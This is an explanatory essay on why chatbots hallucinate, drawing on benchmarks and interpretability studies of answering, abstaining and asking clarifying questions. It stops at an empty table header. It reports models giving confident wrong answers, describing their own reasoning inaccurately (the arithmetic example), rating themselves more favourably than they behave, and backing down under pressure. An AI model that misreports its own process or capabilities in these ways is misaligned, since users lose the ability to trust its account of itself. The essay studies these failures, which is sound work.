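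According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must give wrong answers to about 12 per cent of the questions and partial answers or none to the remaining 9 per cent or so. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent.

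That 4 per cent is not comparable with Fable 5.2's 12, because Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. By that formula, Fable 5.2's rate is about 57 per cent. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, regardless of how often that happens, so a model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates in the test, at 8 per cent, which it could achieve by abstaining on nearly every question.

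| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Artificial Analysis) | Right answers | All questions | Claude Fable 5.2: 79% |
| Share wrong (calculated from the same scores) | Wrong answers | All questions | Claude Fable 5.2: about 12% |
| Share of full answers that are wrong (also calculated) | Wrong answers | Right and wrong answers together | Claude Fable 5.2: about 13% |
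| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Wrong answers | Wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon: 4%; Claude Fable 5.2: about 57% |

The third row applies to someone who has just received a definite answer. But it covers only specialist questions with published answers, and the results could be far worse for a question about a private person.

Longer replies also pose a problem because they contain many claims, any of which could be wrong. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5, counts errors by claim and by response. For the older GPT-4o, 12.9 per cent of claims were incorrect, but 20.6 per cent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 per cent.

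Some published hallucination rates seem to measure what a model says about itself rather than about people or events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.2 per cent. The accompanying text says that Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities a third as often as Sol in an evaluation. The two scores have about the same ratio, so the benchmark probably measures those claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed Astra's figure to 2 per cent within hours of the first version and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical document released with the model doesn't give the number of test items.

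## What happens inside a model that lacks the answer

A chatbot could decline questions it can't answer if something in its processing marked them. A language model computes each word-piece in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers have looked for such a signal by recording these numbers. They can also change the numbers partway through and see whether the reply changes. This gives better evidence than recording alone, because a pattern may accompany an answer without affecting it.

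### Recognising a name

The clearest results are about names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the second. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has similar features.

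Suppose someone asks Gemma when Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, was born. The early layers combine the parts of the name at its last word-piece, where the unknown-name feature becomes active in the middle layers. Later layers would normally fetch stored facts about a player and carry them to the end of the question, where the answer begins, but the feature weakens their attention to the name, and Gemma declines to answer. When the researchers boosted the known-name feature and asked the same question, Gemma made up an answer. Boosting the unknown-name feature instead made it decline a question about a famous basketball player.

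*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this account, the model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal. Michael Jordan's name suppresses it, and the model correctly answers "basketball". The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, is also familiar enough to suppress it. But the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers, and instead gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote.

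So recognising a name is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact, and it doesn't guarantee that the stored facts are right. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an online forum post, Gemma confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, even though the recognition features still operate.

The two accounts differ on whether declining is simply the default. If it were in Gemma, as it seems to be in Claude, boosting the known-name feature should have sharply reduced refusals. It reduced them only slightly, whereas removing the unknown-name feature reduced them a lot, so Gemma's refusals seem to depend more on an active signal of unfamiliarity. The evidence about Claude comes from selected cases, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

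Neither study covers a question about "my sister". Both words are very common, so a mechanism that reacts to unfamiliar names probably would not react much to them.

### A signal that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of unanswerable questions. Some have no definite answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which the researchers removed. The last two kinds are most like the woman's question about her father's will. The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families.

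Before a model replies, it scores every word-piece that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among those that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive result means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6 per cent of cases, this margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

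The margin gave some indication of whether a question was answerable. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But on average 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, ranging from 11 per cent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent in Gemma 3 4B.

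The researchers traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 per cent. The components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, so the model already leans towards answering when those that favour abstaining act, and these are often too weak to reverse it. Multiplying the output of the answer-favouring components by ten got rid of nearly all needless refusals, but multiplying the output of the abstention-favouring ones by a thousand hardly reduced unsupported answers.

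This is puzzling because in Gemma 2, boosting the unknown-name feature produced refusals almost every time. An unfamiliar name may have a dedicated signal that a missing document lacks, but the two groups intervened in different ways, so their results are only loosely comparable. The models also don't use all the information they contain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program on the activity of these components, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did.

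In March, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) made the stronger claim, in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, that models reliably detect uncertain inputs but that this detection barely affects their output. They have since rewritten the paper with a new title and a narrower question, and they report that an error in an earlier version distorted several of its numbers. Nguyen and colleagues' results are now the better evidence for a weak link between internal uncertainty and output.

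### Right answers that lose

When a model gets a question wrong, the right answer may still be somewhere in its activations. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put 500 factual questions to each of 13 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used three methods to read the activations in the middle layers. In the eight main models, each method found that the right answer stood out from similar wrong ones in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the failures, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for a control method trained on scrambled labels. But all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of the failures, so whether a model counts as having the answer depends a lot on the method used.

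The researchers then raised the internal support for the right answer to the level typical of questions the model answers correctly. The right first word-piece now scored highest in 83 to 92 per cent of the cases the model had got wrong, but only 31 to 38 per cent of the full answers were correct. The procedure also requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so it can't serve as a remedy.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 24 per cent to "Saint", 13 per cent to "C" (for "Cathedral") and 12 per cent to "St", so ways of starting the right answer had about half the probability in total. But the most likely single word-piece was "Mos", as in "Moscow", at 31 per cent. The researchers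 had set the model to always choose the most likely word-piece, so it started on the wrong answer.

By their measure, in between 16 and 47 per cent of wrong answers, the model had given the start of the right answer a probability of at least 20 per cent. The share was lowest in the smallest models and highest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In cases like Saint Basil's, models not trained for conversation gave the winning wrong word-piece a probability of about 30 per cent, whatever their size. In models trained for conversation, that probability rose with size, reaching 57 per cent in the largest Qwen. Yeom and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more decisive, whether it is right or wrong.

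The figure of 47 per cent includes many errors in which the model may not have had the answer. In about four fifths of these cases, the model started correctly and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was the economist Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had the full answer. Clear cases like Saint Basil's account for only 3 to 10 per cent of all wrong answers.

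These findings are compatible, but they describe different failures. Ruscio and Thompson, like Yeom and colleagues, studied questions with a known answer that the model might contain, so a different wording might bring it out. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions where the model had no answer to find and should have abstained. The question about the father's will is of this second kind. All three teams used models whose activations anyone can inspect. Outsiders can't examine the largest commercial models this way, so these percentages may not apply to them.

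### Measuring how much the answers vary

Calculating semantic entropy, the measure of scatter that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, does not require access to a model's activations. Suppose the woman starts ten new conversations and in each one asks what her father left her. Some replies say "the house" and others "the family home", but these count as the same answer because each implies the other. If p is the share of replies with a given meaning, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the meanings.

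| Meaning | Replies | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The savings | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| An equal split with her sister | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

With ten replies, the highest possible value is 2.30, which occurs when they all differ in meaning. A value of 1.03 is a good reason to suspect that the model is guessing. Counting meanings rather than wordings matters because a model that consistently gives one answer may still phrase it ten ways.

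The method misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers asked an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, whether to walk or drive when driving was right. In 210 runs with varied instructions, it chose walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. When the instructions required a structured answer, all 40 randomly sampled replies chose walking, so their entropy was zero even though every one was wrong. Letting the model reason first barely helped, since it still chose walking in at least 85 per cent of the sampled runs under every set of instructions.

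*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes that a model's expressions of doubt should match how much its answers vary. That would help in the case of the father's will, but a model that met this standard perfectly would still be emphatic about walking, because its answers there vary so little.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Most users skip sampling and simply ask the chatbot to explain itself. Lindsey and colleagues compared such an explanation with the model's internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features worked out the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.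 That method works and is common in texts about arithmetic, but it isn't what the researchers saw the model do. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings and praised their softness also gave a plausible explanation that didn't match how they had chosen.

Conversation alone can't establish whether such a report is accurate, because a made-up account can sound just like a true one. To have something to check reports against, Anthropic added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), then asked the model about its internal state. Models sometimes detected the addition and correctly named the concept, which Anthropic calls a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Self-reports therefore aren't always invented, but detecting a planted concept doesn't show that a model can explain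 why it produced one sentence rather than another. Researchers are also building tools that don't rely on self-reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that translates activations into ordinary language.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often small and large models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They also asked the models to predict these rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave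 a correlation of 0.28, so their answers seem to reflect general beliefs about chatbots. Models also described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

The question "Are you sure?" puts the model under this sort of pressure. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found two opposing biases. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them what a fictitious adviser model had chosen and how accurate it supposedly was. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 33 per cent of runs when the researchers hid its first answer from it, and in 13 per cent when they showed it. When its first answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, it never switched.

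The other bias is overreaction to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in this example to about 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by about the right amount.

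Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

The experiment didn't test the question "Are you sure?", but its findings suggest why a chatbot's reply to it is hard to interpret. Seeing its earlier answer makes the chatbot more likely to repeat it, while the implied disagreement makes it more likely to back down. The user has supplied no new evidence, so whether the chatbot stands by "your sister is angry" or apologises and withdraws it, the reply doesn't show whether the claim is true.

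The percentage a chatbot gives when asked how confident it is can be misleading. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are often underconfident on easy tests but overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, where users most need an accurate percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also reports that six open-weight models gave up to 26 per cent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

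Asking a chatbot "How do you know?" is more useful when it has searched the web, because it can name a page that the user can open. There is no such page for the claim that the sister is angry. The chatbot would probably point out that the sister left the funeral early and hasn't replied for nine days, but the woman supplied both facts herself, and they fit grief or illness just as well. She can judge this reply as an argument, as she would a friend's, but she shouldn't take it as a record of how the chatbot arrived at its claim.

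## Why chatbots answer when they should ask

Before telling the woman that her sister was angry, the chatbot could have asked whether anyone else had heard from the sister. Chatbots seldom ask such questions, even though asking is often the only way they can learn a private fact.

### What no training can supply

Let F be a private fact, such as what the father left in his will. Let T be all the text the model can read while it replies, K the general knowledge it has from training, and A its answer. The model computes A from T and K, plus a randomising step that has nothing to do with the will. If it has no other route to F, then

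P(F | T, K, A) = P(F | T, K)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". The equation means that someone who already has the text and the general knowledge learns nothing about the will from the answer. Suppose that in 40 per cent of families that match everything the woman has typed, the father left the house to the daughter who is asking. If the chatbot tells her "Your father left you the house", the chance that he did is still 40 per cent, however confident or detailed the reply. A better model may estimate the 40 per cent more accurately and pick the most likely outcome more often. But over many such families, no model can be right more often than the most likely outcome occurs.

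The answer can still be useful to her, because people rarely notice everything a text implies. Suppose she pastes in a month of messages, and in one her sister mentions that she will be at sea without a signal until the 20th. The chatbot could correctly explain the silence from that line, which the woman had forgotten, without adding anything to T. It can also pass on general knowledge she lacks, such as how common it is for grieving people to withdraw.

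To do better than that, the chatbot needs more text. A web search sometimes supplies it, but for most private facts the user is the only available source.

### What a question is worth

Every question costs the user some effort, so it is worth asking only if the answer could change the reply. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, turn this into a formula. The value of a question is how good the best reply would be on average after hearing the answer, minus how good the best reply would be now:

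V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question the chatbot asks, o is the user's answer, y is a possible reply, and U(y) is how useful that reply is to the user. E is an average weighted by probability, and max_y means choosing the best reply.

Suppose the chatbot must advise the woman either to wait or to phone today, and that the right advice scores 1 and the wrong advice 0. Given what she has typed, waiting is right with a probability of 0.6, so the best reply has an expected score of 0.6. The chatbot could first ask whether anyone else has heard from her sister. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and that waiting is right with a probability of 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no". The chatbot should then advise waiting after a "yes" and phoning after a "no", when phoning is right with a probability of 0.7.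 The expected score becomes the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8, so asking the question adds 0.2. Asking the sister's age would add nothing if the advice stayed the same whatever the answer.

### How often models guess at a missing detail

A question is underspecified if it lacks information needed to settle its answer. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of questions associated with hallucination. They analysed 369,837 queries, which they call "real-world" although the queries came from 13 datasets used to test question answering. GPT-4o answered six rewordings of each query. They graded a query as safe if none of the answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

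Of the features studied, lack of specificity had the strongest link with risk, multiplying the odds of a worse grade by about 2.4. For example, if 20 per cent of specific queries had a given grade or worse, about 37 per cent of unspecific ones would. This is a correlation, and vague questions may be harder for other reasons. The figure also doesn't adjust for differences between the datasets.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, avoids the problem by comparing two versions of each question. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once without the key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers.

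| Outcome | Complete question | Key detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for the detail, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The five models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on about a third of the incomplete questions, with little difference between them. Wrong answers didn't become more common overall, because the models attempted fewer answers. But when a model did answer, it was wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent with the detail included. These percentages cover different sets of questions, so the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions give a cleaner comparison. In those cases, removing the detail turned a right answer into a wrong one 97 times, and a wrong answer into a right one only 20 times.

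A model can guess honestly by stating its assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache." Only 5.7 per cent of the attempted answers to incomplete questions did this or mentioned that something was missing.

The figure of 33.7 per cent depends almost entirely on a correction. The two people who scored the replies had marked many requests for information as wrong answers, contrary to the scoring rules. With help from an AI system, the researchers later relabelled 247 replies as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions, and they account for all but one of the replies behind the 33.7 per cent. The correction looks justified, because it follows rules the researchers had set beforehand and they published every relabelled reply.

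The study has other limits. It included no commercial chatbots, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The researchers also instructed them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, but excluding these leaves a similar increase in the error rate, from 34.1 to 48.8 per cent. Most importantly for private matters, the missing detail was always public. A model asked about "this chief" can try the most famous one, but it has no similar way to guess what is in an unknown man's will.

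### Hedging as a signal of error

Readers often can't spot a chatbot's guesses by their wording. Sadi and colleagues checked each answer for hedges such as "I think" or "might" that the model used without being asked how sure it was. They found none in 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers, though some of these contained a weaker qualifier such as "likely", which they did not count. Hedges appeared in 27.3 per cent of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 per cent of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

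Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others, 64.0 per cent of the time compared with 40.2 per cent. But if we pick one wrong and one right answer at random and guess that the more hesitant one is wrong, tossing a coin when they are equally hesitant, we are right only 56 per cent of the time. A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but a reader who checked only hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors.

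### What people leave out

Sadi and colleagues chose which detail to remove, but ordinary users leave details out because they don't know which ones matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios that doctors had written, then decided what care they needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites.

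When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and did worse than those without a chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked.

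Missing details explain only part of the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The users' difficulty is less likely to have gone away, since people without medical training still can't tell which symptoms a doctor would want to hear about, a problem doctors deal with by interviewing their patients.

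### Why asking loses out

Chatbots in early 2026 rarely asked for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information from them in two steps. For instance, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" would first lose "summarize" and then the bullet points, leaving "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro began with a question for only 1.6 to 10.8 per cent of the trimmed requests, and smaller models did so even less often.

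Models sometimes answer an ambiguous question even when they can recognise that it is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most of the models said yes 60 to 80 per cent of the time. But they nearly always answered when given the question itself, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time. They asked even less when the researchers added relevant passages from Wikipedia. The 60 to 80 per cent figure overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, though, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

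Both teams blame the training that follows pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers mostly train on single exchanges, in which the model gets one message and writes one reply. The benefit of a clarifying question appears only in the model's next reply, so this training doesn't reward asking one. Su and Cardie add that human raters score replies for how helpful they seem, and a complete answer seems more helpful than a question. Tests that give no points for abstaining also encourage models to answer.

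*The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) shows how the delay caused by a question can count against asking it. Litvak and Liu wrote 30 requests for personal advice, such as whether to take a job, and gave five models a checklist of areas of the user's life that the model knew nothing about, including health, money, dependants and past attempts. They reasoned that a model asks only about the gaps in its knowledge that it considers. It may ask about the salary and the commute, but not about a sick parent.

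With the checklist, the models mentioned about twice as many relevant unknowns, and all five gave less harmful advice. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful advice fell from 16.3 to 2.0 per cent. But GPT-5.2, which graded the replies, rated DeepSeek's as less useful with the checklist, at 2.94 out of 5 instead of 3.30. Claude Sonnet 4's rating barely changed. When the researchers supplied answers to Claude's questions and had it reply again, its rating rose from 3.24 to 3.51 with the checklist and fell from 3.22 to 3.12 without it. The users were invented and the differences are small, but a developer who looked only at first replies would miss the improvement that can follow once a user answers the chatbot's questions.

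Users have their own reasons to prefer an immediate answer. A chatbot that asked six questions before suggesting a recipe would be tiresome. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that extra questions made more work for the user, and performance often levelled off or declined, partly because the replies to them filled the context with irrelevant material.

Single-exchange training and raters' preferences are a plausible explanation for the habit, and experiments that reward questions change the behaviour a great deal. But these studies don't prove that either one caused it, because nobody in them trained otherwise identical models with and without these influences.

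### Teaching a model when to ask

Simply telling a model to ask doesn't work well. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B an instruction that encouraged questions, it asked on 38 to 47 per cent of the trimmed requests, up from about 2 per cent. They take this as evidence that the model had the ability all along, but it also asked on 43 per cent of the complete requests, where nothing was missing. The instruction made it ask more without making it much better at telling when it should. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) similarly reports that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information.

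A prompt can work better if it lets a model both ask and answer. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, includes a prompt that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and still offer guidance under stated assumptions. The developers tried this prompt on four models, and all four scored higher on a medical test with it.

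Training gives larger gains. Zhang and colleagues had one model propose several questions at each point in a conversation, while another played the user and revealed a missing detail only when asked for it. They scored each question by how much missing information it drew out immediately and by how good the final answer was likely to be, then trained Qwen to favour questions that scored higher than the alternatives at the same point. After training, Qwen asked questions on 88 to 91 per cent of the trimmed requests and 5 per cent of the complete ones. The gain was smaller on an unfamiliar set of ambiguous factual questions, where it asked 16 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

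A weakness of this work is that the simulated user always has the missing detail and always gives it when asked. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real people did. Their performance on a given scenario also showed no relation to that of the real people.

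M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with simulated users, some of whom ran out of patience. They then tested it with 76 people, who used it in 456 sessions to produce pictures that matched a reference image. With the trained model, people got closer matches while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is good evidence that a chatbot can ask better questions without asking more of them. But the participants could see the image they were trying to match, whereas the woman can't see her sister's reasons.

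### Whether the newest models ask more

Developers have wanted this behaviour for some time. In its published guidance, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at judging unclear instructions, filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. This description is close to the rule in the formula, but OpenAI was describing its own product.

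Independent results are mixed. *NFTBench* (2026) tests AI agents on software tasks involving NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership, and some of the tasks require the agent to ask for clarification. Ten of the 15 models solved at most 30 per cent of the constructed tasks that required clarification. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest overall score, failed only three of the 79 constructed tasks of all kinds, so it evidently did much better on those requiring clarification. The best current models may therefore have improved on the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries. However, software tasks are a poor guide to questions about a family, because advice that lacks a fact does not fail visibly, as a program that lacks a setting often does.

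### Questions that hide the gap

How a user words a question also affects whether the chatbot detects that something is missing. Two of these studies tested the model gpt-oss-120b. It asked or declined on 31.7 per cent of Sadi and colleagues' questions with an obvious gap, such as "this chief", but began with a question on only 2 to 4 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' trimmed requests. The studies counted slightly different things, but much of the difference probably arises because a model can produce some sort of reply to most vague requests.

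When a woman asks a chatbot "What is my sister's name?", the missing information is obvious. Nothing in the question suggests an answer, and she would recognise a wrong name at once. The chatbot will probably reply that she hasn't mentioned it. Outright inventions about the user seem rare in such conditions. In Litvak and Liu's test, models without stored notes made up a fact about the user in at most 1 per cent of replies.

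"Is my sister angry about the will?" doesn't obviously lack information, because it suggests an answer that the chatbot can simply accept. A user who asks "How long should I give her to get over the will?" already assumes she is angry and wants only a number. A chatbot can answer "about a month" without inventing any facts, so a low rate of invention doesn't mean the advice is sound. In the same test, before the researchers added the checklist, between 5 and 19 per cent of replies contained harmful advice. Bean and colleagues saw something similar among their participants, several of whom mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model could say.

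A built-in assumption isn't always a problem. Watson and colleagues found that it raised the odds of a worse grade by only about 6 per cent, probably because most assumptions in test questions are true. The woman's assumption might be false, and the chatbot can't check it. She could make it clear again that information is missing by asking what might explain nine days of silence and what the chatbot would need to know to choose between the explanations.

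## Guessing what an absent person thinks or meant

The woman could answer some of a chatbot's questions, such as whether anyone else has heard from her sister or whether the sisters have quarrelled before. She couldn't tell it what her sister is thinking, because that is what she wants to know. So "What did she mean?" differs from a question about "this chief", where the user can add the missing name.

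### One silence, several motives

A classic idea in attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, is that people explain someone's behaviour by comparing it with how that person acts on other occasions and how other people act. Here, it would help to know whether the sister has gone quiet before. If she is replying to all her friends, the silence probably has something to do with the woman. If the whole family has stopped answering messages since the funeral, grief is a better explanation. The woman's message describes one person on one occasion, so it allows none of these comparisons.

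Bayes' rule shows what follows. Let S be what the woman reported, the early departure and the nine days of silence. Let A be anger about the will and G be grief, treated as alternatives. Then

P(A | S) / P(G | S) = P(A) / P(G) × P(S | A) / P(S | G)

The last fraction compares how likely an angry sister would be to behave this way with how likely a grieving sister would be. If both are equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the message doesn't change the odds. A chatbot that still rates anger as more likely must be relying on a general idea of how often wills make sisters angry, or on the woman's own suspicion. Her suspicion is some evidence, since she has known her sister all her life, but the chatbot can't determine whether it comes from that knowledge or from nine days of worrying.

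Blaming the sister would take even more information. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that, according to attribution theorists, people weigh before they blame someone: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to. The researchers put 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame to 32 models. The models' answers agreed only partly with those of two psychology experts, though larger models did better. In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader does and picks that building anyway. A model can reason about blame here because the text states who knew what, whereas the woman's message doesn't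 even mention whether her sister has seen the texts.

### What fills the gap

When the facts don't establish someone's motive, readers infer it from their general expectations, and a model's expectations differ from most people's. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with 867 people in two groups. The models and the people judged a fictional physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models largely agreed with people that reporting the fraud showed better character, but they disagreed about why the physician had done it. People rated the whistleblower as no more motivated to help others than the physician who kept quiet, while every model rated the whistleblower as more motivated, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. Overall, the models rated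 helpful motives about a point higher than people did and hostile motives about a point lower. Because the physician was fictional, there was no true motive against which to check either set of ratings.

Irrelevant details can also change how a chatbot explains the same act. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 pairs of messages in which the user admits to bad behaviour, such as spending the money set aside for feeding a couple's bees. The messages in each pair differed only in the user's gender and, in conflicts between partners, the partner's gender. Across ten models, replies about conflicts between partners put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women, and gave women more sympathetic explanations. These results rely on a model's scoring of the replies. The wrongdoer was also always the user, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot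 would judge an absent brother more harshly than an absent sister.

### Four ways to close an open question

Chatbots often turn an ambiguous situation into one settled account or course of action instead of admitting that several explanations fit. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) call this interpretive closure in *What Did They Mean?*. They wrote 24 prompts about romance, friendship, work, and teachers and students, inspired by situations that one of them had encountered. Each situation had several plausible explanations that called for different responses, and nobody could check what the other person intended. In one, a woman laughs at everything the user says all evening, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once, under an instruction that described the situation as ambiguous.

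The researchers found that only 9 of the 72 replies (12.5 per cent) kept the uncertainty, meaning that they acknowledged it, didn't settle on one reading, and gave no advice that assumed one. The other 63 treated the question as settled in at least one of the ways below, and many did so in several, so the counts overlap. The examples about the sister are invented.

| Route to closure | How it might sound in a reply about the sister | Replies |
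|---|---|---|
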